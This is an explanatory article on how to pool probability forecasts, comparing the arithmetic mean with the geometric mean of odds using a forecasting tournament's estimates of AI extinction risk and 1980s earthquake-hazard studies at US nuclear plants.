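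Both groups put every one of these outcomes below 50%. When all the forecasts for an event are below 50%, the arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean of odds, so it scores at least as well if the event happens. For the Olympiad, the arithmetic mean of the two groups' figures is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%. A set of questions in which many events happened despite low forecasts would favour the arithmetic mean, whereas the Metaculus questions, where people overestimated the chance of "yes", favoured the geometric mean of odds.

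The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and estimates of long-range risk, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so weighting by accuracy would give no clear reason to raise or lower the estimate for AI.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute says it plans to work on methods for improving low-probability forecasts.

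### From 1% to one in a million

The pooling rules differ most on very low probabilities, where these comparisons provide little evidence. In Sevilla's simulations of groups of ten forecasters, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds were usually within 3 percentage points of each other when nearly all the answers lay between 10% and 90%. When the answers ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference could reach about 18 points.

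The Metaculus data recorded each forecast as a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues changed forecasts of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. In both cases, a forecast from someone who thought an event practically impossible counts the same as a forecast of 1 in 100. These tests therefore contain no estimates such as one in a billion, the kind to which the geometric mean of odds is most vulnerable.

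Could researchers run a better test on unlikely events? Suppose one rule gives 1% for every question in a set and another gives 0.1%. If a question's event doesn't happen, this favours 0.1% by a factor of

0.999 / 0.990 = 1.0091.

It takes 331 questions in a row without an event for the results to be 20 times as likely under a probability of 0.1% as under 1%. A single event is ten times as likely under 1%, which cancels the evidence from about 254 questions without one.

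To distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.1% with at least 95% accuracy, whichever is true, we need about 630 independent questions. We would expect about six events if the rate were 1% and 0.6 if it were 0.1%, so we would choose 1% if three or more happened and 0.1% otherwise. With 38 questions and no events, the evidence would favour 0.1% by a factor of only 1.4.

The tournament's forecasts put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 0.120% under the arithmetic mean and 0.0055% under the geometric mean of odds. Telling these figures apart with the same reliability would take even more questions, about 4,000 independent ones. They would have to be about other rare events on which people disagreed as much as they do about AI, since nobody can observe 4,000 separate chances of human extinction. Many questions about the same war or technology would not be independent, so they would count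 as far fewer.

### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

Estimates of earthquake risk at American nuclear plants had a similar problem with extreme answers. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately estimated how often strong shaking would hit plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are rare there, so both relied heavily on expert judgement. Livermore's study covered 69 sites, and the Institute's covered most of the same ones.

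*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' arithmetic means differed greatly at most sites, but their medians were much closer. The National Research Council, which reviewed that work, notes that Livermore's means were consistently higher and attributes this partly to the weight that arithmetic averages give to the largest numbers.

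Budnitz and colleagues warn that one person's indefensibly high probability can outweigh everyone else's, and say that this had happened in some studies. The combined estimate can then be one that nobody, including that person, considers representative of the field. Budnitz and colleagues don't name the studies, but Livermore's results were reported both with all five of its ground-motion experts and with only four, so the analysts evidently thought that one expert could make a large difference.

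The National Research Council found, however, that both studies put the sites in roughly the same order by mean hazard, even though their hazard figures were far apart. Livermore later questioned its experts again, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the revised estimates. Better questioning reduced the difference between the two studies' means from powers of ten to small factors. *A Proposed Approach to Seismic Scope Re-Assessment* (Sewell, 1994), a report for the regulator, notes that the revision generally lowered the mean hazard substantially at all sites but did not significantly change the pattern from site to site.

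The lower figures still affected what the plants had to do. The regulator had originally set the depth of each plant's earthquake review partly by comparing sites with one another. That comparison had hardly changed, so it gave little reason to relax any review. Sewell proposed also using the absolute level of risk, which qualified 18 plants for a less extensive review.

The order probably stayed the same because the same experts' models applied across the whole region. An expert who expected unusually strong shaking would have raised the estimates for most sites together. Estimates for AI and nuclear war have less in common. The person who gave AI about 92% in the tournament may not be the person who gave nuclear war about 50%, and the two answers don't come from a shared model. The ranking held there too because the arithmetic mean exceeded the geometric mean by about the same factor for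 both risks, but this may not be true for other outcomes or dates.

The earthquake studies can't show which average was more accurate, because severe shaking is very rare at any one plant. They do show that much of the disagreement came from how analysts had questioned the experts, which no method of averaging could have revealed.

Budnitz and colleagues therefore give more advice about working with experts than about formulas. They want experts to share data and discuss one another's models before giving final estimates. Each expert should evaluate the whole range of views instead of defending one. A small team leads the discussions, combines the results and takes responsibility for them. It tries to represent what informed specialists in general think, including where they disagree, without pressing the panel to agree on one answer.

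They prefer equal weights only if the experts are equally credible, rely on one another's information to about the same extent, and fairly represent the wider field. A panel can easily fail the last condition. Suppose one of five experts holds an extreme view and the other four hold views common in the field. If four more specialists with common views joined, the extreme view's weight would fall from one-fifth to one-ninth. The team may reduce an expert's weight for this reason, and the organisations that paid for the guidance preferred this to "stiff adherence to an equal weighting scheme".

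In their guidance, Budnitz and colleagues don't expect the team to scrutinize every unusual estimate equally. Reducing the weight of an expert whose estimate is lower than average would hardly affect the mean, so they consider it not worth the argument. This reasoning only works for an arithmetic mean. An analyst using the geometric mean of odds would have to examine very low estimates as carefully as very high ones, and there are many very low estimates for AI. Budnitz and colleagues also warn against giving decision-makers only the mean when uncertainty is very large.

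In 2012 the NRC said that the guidance had provided the framework for many earthquake studies over the previous 15 years. Applying it to AI would be harder. Superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament also had months of structured discussion, but they still disagreed about as much as before. Under the guidance, the team would have to decide how much of the informed community each view represents, and defend that decision to the experts and the public. For AI, people also disagree about who belongs to that community.
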